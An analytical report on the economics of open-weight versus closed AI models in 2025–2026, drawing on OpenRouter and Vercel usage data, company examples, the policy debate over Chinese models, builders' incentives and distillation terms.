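Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, although those tokens cost six times as much on average as open models' tokens. Closed models also brought in 96% of the revenue. In one week of September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, the best-selling open models.

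### The $24.8 billion that buyers might have saved

Closed models cost more but scored only slightly higher on benchmarks. Weighted by use, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In the first half of 2024, open models took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed model's score on that test. A year later they took 13. Some cheap open models scored higher than popular closed ones. Customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, even though GPT-4.1 scored 67% on GPQA and cost $2 per million input tokens, while Qwen3 235B scored 75% and cost $0.18.

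Nagle and Yue call a closed model "dominated" if, in the same week, some open model scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. They then calculated what customers would have saved between June and August by moving all the dominated models' work to those open models:

$$\text{saving} = \sum_m T_m\,(P_m - P'_m)$$

Here $T_m$ is the number of tokens processed by dominated model $m$, $P_m$ is its price and $P'_m$ is the price of its open replacement. The result ranged from 57% to 80% of everything customers spent on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%, depending on the benchmark and on whether customers pick the cheapest replacement, the highest-scoring one or the best value.

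Nagle and Yue get their headline figure of $24.8 billion by applying that percentage, 70.6%, to the whole market for model use through APIs, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025. They estimate OpenRouter's own revenue that year at $182 million, about 0.5% of the market.

The market estimate is also uncertain. It starts from a survey-based figure of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assumes exponential growth, which makes the second half three times as large as the first. If spending had stayed level, the saving would be about $12 billion. Two other ways of sizing the market give larger totals, so the saving could be as high as $48 billion. Nagle and Yue describe the market figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, so the saving is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

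OpenRouter's customers chose a service designed for switching between models, so they are probably more willing than other buyers to try open models. Nagle and Yue therefore consider their estimate conservative. But they count every input token at full price, and caching can cut a closed model's bill by more than half. The real saving would be smaller for customers who reuse long prompts.

### Why a better score may not mean a better model

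The four benchmarks in the study cover science questions, general knowledge, competition programming and people's votes on chat answers. None of them tests whether a model can work on a large program for an hour without breaking something. This gap matters because Anthropic took most of the revenue, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that its models usually accounted for more than 60% of OpenRouter spending on programming.

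The calculation also assumes that the replacement needs the same number of tokens. DeepSeek's R1, one of the open models that most often came out ahead, writes long reasoning before it answers. A customer who switched to it from GPT-4o-mini, a closed model that does not do this, could pay for many more tokens per answer.

Nagle and Yue acknowledge that buyers may have good reasons for their choices. In most versions of their analysis, open models got 63 to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. This shows that something other than price and benchmarks affects the choice, but the analysis doesn't identify what. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports Nagle's view that switching is expensive at first because companies build software around a closed model and refine it. The estimated saving leaves out that expense.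 Nagle also thinks that some companies have reasonable worries about reliability or regulation, while others wrongly believe that using an open model makes their private data public.

The $24.8 billion is mostly an estimate of what customers might have saved with large, general open models, so it is of limited use for judging small ones. Most of the savings come from six open models or families, all with more than 100 billion parameters: DeepSeek R1 and V3, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. The study also leaves out fine-tuned models, including those with LoRA adapters, so it doesn't cover the kind of use that Lambert recommends. Customers could also have made some of these savings by switching to newer, cheaper closed models.

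### Small models lose share to medium ones

The OpenRouter study by Aubakirova and colleagues separates open models by size. It covers 100 trillion tokens, and most of its analysis runs from November 2024 to November 2025. Over that year, open models' share of all tokens grew to about a third. Among open models, those under 15 billion parameters lost share to medium and large ones.

Medium models had hardly any users until Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024. Mistral Small 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b then attracted users too. According to the study, people chose these models because they wanted a balance between ability and efficiency. That fits the tests of narrow tasks, where most open models that came close to frontier models without extra training were medium-sized.

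Medium models still didn't dominate. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens over the year, more than the next three builders' models combined. Most of DeepSeek's popular models were versions of V3 and R1, which have 671 billion parameters each.

The study is weaker evidence about business use than its size suggests, because more than half of the tokens on open models went to roleplay, such as interactive stories and games. Another 15 to 20% went to programming. OpenRouter estimated these shares by categorizing a sample of about 0.25% of prompts. People who want a more convincing fictional character have good reason to switch from a small model to a larger one, but a company sorting support tickets may not.

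OpenRouter also can't count requests that never pass through it. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a reply from Mozilla.ai, argues that its data therefore misses the cheapest models, because people run them on laptops and gaming cards with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. It suggests that these models are widely used to translate on a device, write summaries and process local data. It gives the example of farmers in East Africa, who can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

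Mozilla.ai's objection is sound, though the company gives no usage figures and ends by promoting its own tool for tracking local use. The OpenRouter study itself acknowledges that total use of small models may have grown even as their share on the platform fell. OpenRouter's figures also miss the kind of use that matters most to this report. For instance, they would not include Airbnb's fine-tuned model for checking prices if Airbnb runs it itself. The study does show that people who rent open models by the token increasingly choose ones with more than 15 billion parameters.

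### Open models overtake closed ones

The balance between open and closed models changed quickly in 2026. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter, and its *AI Gateway production index* (2026) describes traffic from more than 200,000 teams. The table shows open-weight models' share of that traffic.

| Month | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Under 10% | – |
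| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Reported on October 19 | Over 70% | – |

The April and July figures come from Vercel's August report, and the June figures from its July report. The December figure is from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), the August figures are from *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026), and the latest figure is from *Vercel-Index* (heise online, 2026). Kitson gives 13% for April instead of 11%, perhaps because Vercel sometimes revises earlier months, but the trend is far larger than that difference.

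Vaughan-Nichols calculates that a closed-model token cost 7.8 times as much as an open one in August. The price gap was thus about the same as in 2025, but most tokens now came from open models.

Companies also used closed models more in July. The gateway's total tokens rose by 59% from June, and total spending rose by 37%. Given the shares in the table, closed models processed about 43% more tokens, and spending on them rose by about 30%. Open models grew faster, but much of their work must have been new rather than moved from closed models.

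Google lost the most, falling from 24% of tokens to less than 11% in a single month. That works out to about 30% fewer tokens, even though the gateway was growing. According to Vercel, most of Google's lost share went to DeepSeek, especially for personal assistants. Google's strength there had been Gemini Flash, which is also inexpensive. So DeepSeek seems to have taken share mostly from a cheap closed model, and much less from Claude Opus.

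Vercel's gateway figures don't describe the whole market. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, and Vercel benefits when they use many models. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in August that "enterprise adoption is still early". In June, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open model in production, so a minority of them could account for a lot of tokens. The spending figures are also estimates, because Vercel prices every request at the developer's list price.

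The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, drawing on the Financial Times, reports a similar trend on OpenRouter in *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). The article also cites a count by the research firm AlphaSense, which found that American companies' mentions of open models on investor calls in August and September had risen sixfold in a year. But the investor Tunguz wrote in 2026 that open models were still only a fraction of all model use.

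### DeepSeek V4 Flash

In July, DeepSeek V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of all the tokens on Vercel's gateway, 70% more than the next model. This was about half of the tokens processed by open-weight models. Its tokens cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average, so it accounted for only about 1% of spending.

V4 Flash is not a small model by OpenRouter's bands or the NVIDIA group's definition. It is a mixture of experts with 284 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take 142 gigabytes, more than one H100 can hold and far more than fits on a gaming card. It would count as small if judged by its arithmetic per token, because only 13 billion parameters are active for each token.

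V4 Flash's popularity also helps keep it cheap, because hosts can share the cost of each pass among many requests. A company that ran it only for itself, with little traffic, would do better with a model that fits on one chip.

The open models that gained the most spending were larger still. Almost all the growth in open models' share of spending in July came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. K3 is about ten times the size of V4 Flash. It ranked eighth on the gateway by tokens on the last full day of July, two weeks after its release. By then its average request was as long as one to Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that customers were using it for long agent tasks.

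Large models drove the rise of open models in 2026. One of them, V4 Flash, is cheap to run, so buyers could get a low price without using a small model. The rise also partly supports critics of frontier models, because buyers sent an enormous amount of work to a model well below the frontier, as one would expect if much of that work needs only limited ability.

An open model isn't necessarily cheap. Tunguz (2026) compared list prices in July, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The median open model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper.

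### Small models in the same data

Vercel's monthly figures can't show whether small open models gained or lost share, because they count only four builders: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. They leave out Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the families that include most of the small and medium models discussed so far. Adding these families would raise the open-weight total by an unknown amount.

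Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large companies, publishes an index of its customers' traffic. In November 2026, its charts of open-weight use listed the builders of GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi separately and grouped all the others, including those of Gemma and Qwen, as "other". This suggests that the grouped builders had less traffic, although companies that host small models themselves would be missing here too.

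The evidence of demand for small closed models is clearer. GPT-5-nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model, accounted for 85% of the tokens that OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway in July. In the first half of September, OpenAI's Luna and Nano models processed more than twice as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol combined, for about a ninth of the spending. These customers wanted cheap models for simple work and got them from OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, so calling them small is an inference from their prices.

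Developers have also been quick to try a specialised model. In September, TypeSafe AI released Jev, which makes structured decisions for other software and doesn't write free text. Almost 13% of Vercel's paying teams tried it within a day. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* says this was more than twice the share for any other recent release. Lambert asked for models that are excellent at a few dull tasks, and many developers were evidently curious about one. But first-day use doesn't show that they kept using Jev or that it saved them money.

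### How companies divide the work

The largest users already divide their work among models, much as the NVIDIA group proposed. In April, teams that sent more than ten million requests a month to Vercel's gateway regularly used an average of 35 models, while teams that sent 1,000 to 10,000 averaged three. In a typical arrangement, Vercel says, a cheap model identifies the user's intent, a frontier model does the reasoning and a fast model writes a summary.

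Most of the money goes to the more expensive models. In July, Anthropic accounted for 65% of spending but only 30% of tokens. In programming, the gateway's largest use, Anthropic received more than four fifths of the money, although DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens.

Vercel argues that companies pay more per token for work where a mistake would cost more. In April, it cited back-office agents as an example of work that justifies stronger models, but they accounted for 15% of tokens and only 6% of spending, so they cost less per token than average. By June they accounted for 5% of tokens and 14% of spending, which fits its argument. Such a large change in two months suggests that a few big customers, or a change in how Vercel sorts the work, can shift the numbers a lot.

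Teams using expensive models also save money, often by switching to a cheaper large closed model. Claude Fable 5's share of spending on the gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, while the share of Claude Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, rose to 22.5%. Nine in ten teams using Fable 5 cut back, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Anthropic still received 64% of all spending.

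Training a model for one task is harder to justify when companies switch models so often. In July, 81% of tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. Among teams with substantial traffic in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. A quarter cut their cost per token by more than 30%, and another quarter paid at least 20% more. A company may drop its own model before the savings cover the cost of training it. Those savings are most likely to last where general models are slow to match the specialised one, or where the company can't send its data to an outside provider.

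### AT&T, Tinder and other companies

AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day, runs roughly 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心. At that volume, even small differences in price matter. Its data chief, Andy Markus, says the company moves a task to an open model if that model is cheaper and not noticeably less accurate. AT&T also trains open models on its own data, after which they match or outperform closed models on some tasks.

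If AT&T's requests were like the support tickets in the earlier example, it would process 29 million a day. At list prices, that would cost about $37 million a year on GPT-6.2 Sol and $1.6 million on a hosted Gemma 4 26B. Training and upkeep would add very little at that scale, so AT&T could afford to train dozens of specialised models. The example is only illustrative, because these figures don't include AT&T's mix of work or the sizes of its open models.

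The dating company Tinder has begun to send some of its ordinary users' requests to open models because its AI bill has grown rapidly. In January 2026, it expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year. By July, it was on course to spend $10 million. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, said he didn't want to see another tenfold increase. He thinks today's frontier models are good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. His estimate supports Raffel's idea that ability beyond a certain level is wasted, but it doesn't show that a small model is good enough for the same 90%.

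Data centre operator Digital Realty cares more about control. It built an internal chat system on open models and chooses between open and closed models based on how sensitive the data is. Scott Wallace, one of its directors, says the company does not send customer data to outside frontier models. For work with that data, it would have a reason to use an open model even if it cost more than Luna or Haiku.

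Airbnb is the clearest example of a company moving work to a small open model, because it has named the model it trained. The model, Gemma4-E2B, checks Airbnb's listings for misleading prices and is small by every definition in this report. AT&T, Tinder and Digital Realty are also moving work to open models, but their examples don't show that those models are small.

### The objection to Chinese models

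Many of the open models that American companies have adopted come from China, and some politicians object. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report calling the trend a security risk. The Record described the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs acknowledge that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective, and give Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

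The risk depends partly on who runs the model. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't send its data to China. Nagle and Yue list confusion between foreign models and foreign hosts as one reason companies avoid open models unnecessarily. But a company that buys access directly from DeepSeek sends its requests to DeepSeek, and Vercel's monthly shares appear to include such use. Running a model on its own servers also doesn't rid a company of flaws or hidden behaviour that the model may have acquired in training.

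The warning that removal would take years applies more to some companies than to others. A team that rents V4 Flash through a gateway can replace it by changing one line of code, although it should test the replacement first. A company with thirty adapters for a Qwen model would have to retrain them all. AT&T could face a similar problem if any of the models it has customised are Chinese, since a telephone network may well count as sensitive infrastructure.

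Restrictions would mainly affect the large open models that gained the most in 2026. All four builders in Vercel's monthly shares are Chinese. An American company that had to give up V4 Flash could use Amazon's Ergo or Thinking Machines' Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, but it might pay more for either. The choice is easier for small models because Google's Gemma is American. Airbnb could keep its price checker even if it had to stop using Chinese models elsewhere.

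## Who pays for small open models, and whether they depend on large ones

Google lets anyone download its small model Gemma4-E2B for free, including Airbnb, which trained it to check listings for misleading prices. Building such models still costs money, and very little of what users save goes back to the builder.

### Why the builder earns so little

At list prices, a company that sorts a million support tickets a day saves about $2.5 million a year by moving the work from Claude Opus 5.5 to Gemma 4 26B. The company pays a host about $54,000 a year to run Gemma, and the host owes Google nothing. If Google hosted the model itself and kept half of that payment as profit, it would earn $27,000, or about 1% of what the customer saved. A lab that had spent a hypothetical $5 million on such a model would need about 185 customers of that size to recover the money in a year.

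A closed lab also earns little on each ticket, but no rival can download its model and sell access for less. That probably helps explain why so many customers who want a cheap model get it from OpenAI.

Companies that host open models are doing better for now than those that build them, because chips are scarce and margins are wide. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, expects closed labs to win if this continues, because they operate at a larger scale and fit their models to their own data centres.

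A specialised model also has fewer possible users. Only insurers need a model that checks storm claims, and each insurer words its policies differently, so each would still have to train the model on its own records. A builder who wants many users is better off releasing a general model that they can specialise themselves.

Some narrow jobs, such as converting documents or choosing an agent's next step, are much the same everywhere. But a startup that targets one of these jobs may soon face a free competitor. TypeSafe AI's Jev got one on December 1, when NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an open model that does similar work and that companies can train further. Martindale (2026) calls it "Jev-like" in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*.

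### Models that nobody publishes

Lambert complains that hardly anyone builds the smallest useful models for paying work, but he may think so partly because companies don't publish the ones they build. A company that trains a small model on its own records has little reason to release it, since the model might reveal confidential text from its training examples and competitors could use it.

Even people who track open models closely can't count the ones run on private servers. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all the available measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise". Lambert relies mainly on three hosting startups, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, and on open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds probably run many open models too, but he hasn't seen either company publish separate figures for them. None of these sources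 would include a model on an insurer's own server. Lambert thinks the most valuable uses of open models run on private infrastructure, so the supply of small specialists could be much larger than it looks.

Other companies can't reuse a private model, though. If a hundred insurers each spend $50,000 on a claims sorter, they pay $5 million in total for work they could have partly shared.

### The builders and their reasons

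The table lists recent models from five builders that come up in discussions of small open models. Sizes are in billions of parameters, with the number active per token in brackets.

| Builder | Model | Size | Purpose | What the builder hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 31 (all) | General use | Probably customers for its other services |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 (all) | General use | Developers for its cloud |
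| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 124.5 (12) | Text and images | Chip sales |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | 594 (17) | Coding and other agent work | Fees for customising models |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 (3.4) | Agent work on a laptop | Fees for customising models |
| Moondream | Moondream 3 | 9 (2) | Analysing images | Fees for hosted access |

Only Moondream's model is small by the OpenRouter bands, although Google, Alibaba and NVIDIA also publish smaller ones.

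Alibaba rents out computing, and Lambert thinks small Qwen models are a huge opportunity to bring developers to its cloud. In March 2026, Interconnects called the future of the Qwen family uncertain because key team members had left, but Alibaba has continued to release strong small models. In a comparison Thinking Machines published in November, its own Inkling 2 Mini trailed Qwen3.8-27B on some coding tests.

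Google may release its Gemma models for a reason similar to why it gives away Android and Chrome. The investor Bill Gurley argued in 2011 that Google gave those away to stop any other company from getting between it and the people who use its search engine. Lambert, who retells this argument, doesn't think open models protect Google in that way yet. Gemma models were matching Qwen's in adoption by July, according to Lambert and Brand, although Lambert was less sure that researchers would find Gemma as easy to use.

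Thinking Machines, founded by Mira Murati, has the most direct way of earning money from the models it gives away. It sells Tinker, a service that customers use to train models on their own examples. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes this as a bet that companies will care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can customise. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company admits that its first model, Inkling, was not the strongest available and recommends it as a base for customisation.

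Thinking Machines' model names are a poor guide to size. Its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model with 276 billion parameters. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a successor with 594 billion, about forty times this report's upper limit for a small model. At half a byte per parameter, the successor's weights would take up almost 300 gigabytes.

Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model that fits on a laptop and uses about 20 gigabytes of memory. The model runs its middle layers three times for every token, so it can do more reasoning with the same weights. The repetition doesn't help it store more facts, so it relies on search and other tools to make up for what it doesn't know.

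Moondream shows that a company can build a useful small model without first building a large one. Lambert says that it makes some of the best small models for images on a tiny budget, and that they compete with Qwen and Llama on real tasks. (Its founder is a friend of his.)

There are plenty of general models that fit on a laptop. Thinking Machines compares Inkling 2 Mini with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8-27B and Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, so four companies are competing with models of almost the same size. Few companies publish the dull specialist models that Lambert asked for.

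### NVIDIA after Jensen Huang

Lambert says NVIDIA has a lasting reason to support open models. If a few large customers dominate AI, they can develop their own chips and buy fewer of NVIDIA's. Small models suit this strategy even when the NVIDIA chip a company bought to run them sits idle, because NVIDIA has already been paid for it. Martindale describes the December announcements as an effort to get customers to run models locally while the cost of renting chips in Asia was falling.

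When Huang resigned on November 12, NVIDIA put its finance chief, Colette Kress, in charge for now. Lambert expected trouble for open models. The Financial Times also thought Huang's departure could weaken them and help OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

NVIDIA has not announced any such retreat. Kress told investors on November 17 that the company remained committed to open models, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026). The company's plan to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion also appeared unchanged. Two weeks later, NVIDIA announced several specialised open models alongside Nemotron 3.5 Decision. One, CodonFM 5B, has 5 billion parameters and helps biologists design treatments.

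These announcements are weak evidence about future funding, because NVIDIA must have done much of the work while Huang was in charge. A funding cut would show up in the models it releases later in 2027. Even under Huang, NVIDIA didn't give small general models enough priority for Lambert, who said in July that he was pressing the company to release some like Qwen's.

### Large models as teachers

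Developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones. If the large model is open, they can run it on their own chips and produce as many examples as they want. They can train larger models this way too. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to train the first Inkling.

The newest and largest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert says a leading open collection of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old, medium-sized Qwen model. He and many others have tried replacing its answers with those of stronger models, but the student models didn't improve. Nobody knows why, though Lambert suspects that the students' earlier training was too close to Qwen's for them to learn easily from a different teacher.

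Published weights also remain available. If Moonshot stopped building models, companies could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro as a teacher for years. They would need a new teacher for tasks that K3.1 Pro can't do well, but those are unlikely to include sorting tickets or copying invoices.

Some companies don't need a large model as a teacher. A support desk whose staff have sorted tickets by hand for years already has thousands of labelled examples, and those labels may be better than a large model's.

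Reinforcement learning has a different requirement, a grader to score each of the student's attempts. Lambert recalls that one Thinking Machines training run used roughly 20 to 40 million attempts. If scoring an attempt meant reading 50,000 tokens, grading with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 40 cents per attempt at list price, or $8 million to $16 million for the whole run. A lab would rather run a grader on its own chips, which in practice means using its own model or an open one. Brand thinks the grader should be fairly small, since a slow one would hold up the training. A company training a model for one task would need far fewer attempts, so it could more easily afford a closed grader if the owner's terms allowed it.

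### What the closed labs' terms allow

A company that already uses a closed model will probably want to train a small one on the answers in its logs. Under the business terms that OpenAI introduced in November 2023, customers may not use its models' output to develop competing models. But they may use it to build models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. This exception covers an internal ticket sorter but not a model that writes replies to customers, whose owner would have to argue that it doesn't compete with OpenAI's products.

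Anthropic's commercial terms also ban customers from using its services to train competing models. A ticket sorter probably doesn't compete with Claude, but Anthropic's 2025 usage policy more broadly prohibits training AI models on Claude's output without permission, so a careful company would ask first. Both companies sometimes revise their terms, so customers should check the version that applies to their account.

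The condition in OpenAI's exception gives companies another reason to keep their small models private. A company may use a classifier trained on GPT's answers, but it loses the exception if it publishes or sells that classifier. Large open models have an advantage as teachers when their licences don't have this restriction. For example, Thinking Machines chose the Apache 2.0 licence for Inkling 2 Small, so people can train other models on Inkling's output and publish or sell them.

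Some open-weight licences are less permissive. Lambert and Brand noted that MiniMax had been making its licences more restrictive. Tencent's earlier licences excluded users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, but the company released a recent Hunyuan model under the Apache licence.

Disputes over distillation could also affect the supply of open models that can serve as teachers. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The accusation concerns rivals to Claude and GPT, not classifiers that companies build for their own use, but the accused companies build many of the models that others use as teachers. If their progress depended on copying closed models, small models trained on their models' output would indirectly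 depend on closed models too.

People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation helps. Reuters reported in November that one US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In Interconnects, Lambert predicted that new limits on distillation would not decide how far open models trail closed ones. Lambert and Brand argued that if distillation were enough, anyone could match Kimi K3 by training on its answers.

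### The same money and talent

Work on large open models may also take people away from small ones. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says American open-model companies lack talent more than money. He says most of the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are spread over a hundred startups. Someone who works on a trillion-parameter model for a year has no time to find out how small a model can be.

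Alibaba may be an example of this tradeoff. Lambert suspects that its largest models have been less impressive than its small ones because it has so many opportunities to pursue. By contrast, Brand described the researchers at the Chinese labs he and Lambert visited in the spring as teams of two or three hundred people who all wanted to make one model really good and had no side projects. That focus helps the labs keep up with the frontier, but it leaves nobody to work on small models.

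Cancelling a large open model wouldn't free much money for small ones, because investors funding a frontier model want that kind of model, and Alibaba and NVIDIA have separate reasons to support small ones. A lab that has built a large model can probably make a smaller one more cheaply by reusing its data and training methods. Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small about two weeks after Inkling, and Inkling 2 Mini about two weeks after announcing Inkling 2 Small.

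Large open models probably help small ones more than they hurt them, but this supports having a few good teacher models more than making each new one bigger. Large models do much less to increase the supply of ready-made specialist models, because a better teacher model doesn't make it more profitable to release a free model for storm claims. Lambert thinks open-model companies are right to focus on helping businesses train and own their models, but he doesn't know how large that market will be. If it grows, customers will pay to have small models trained for particular jobs and will probably keep most of them private.
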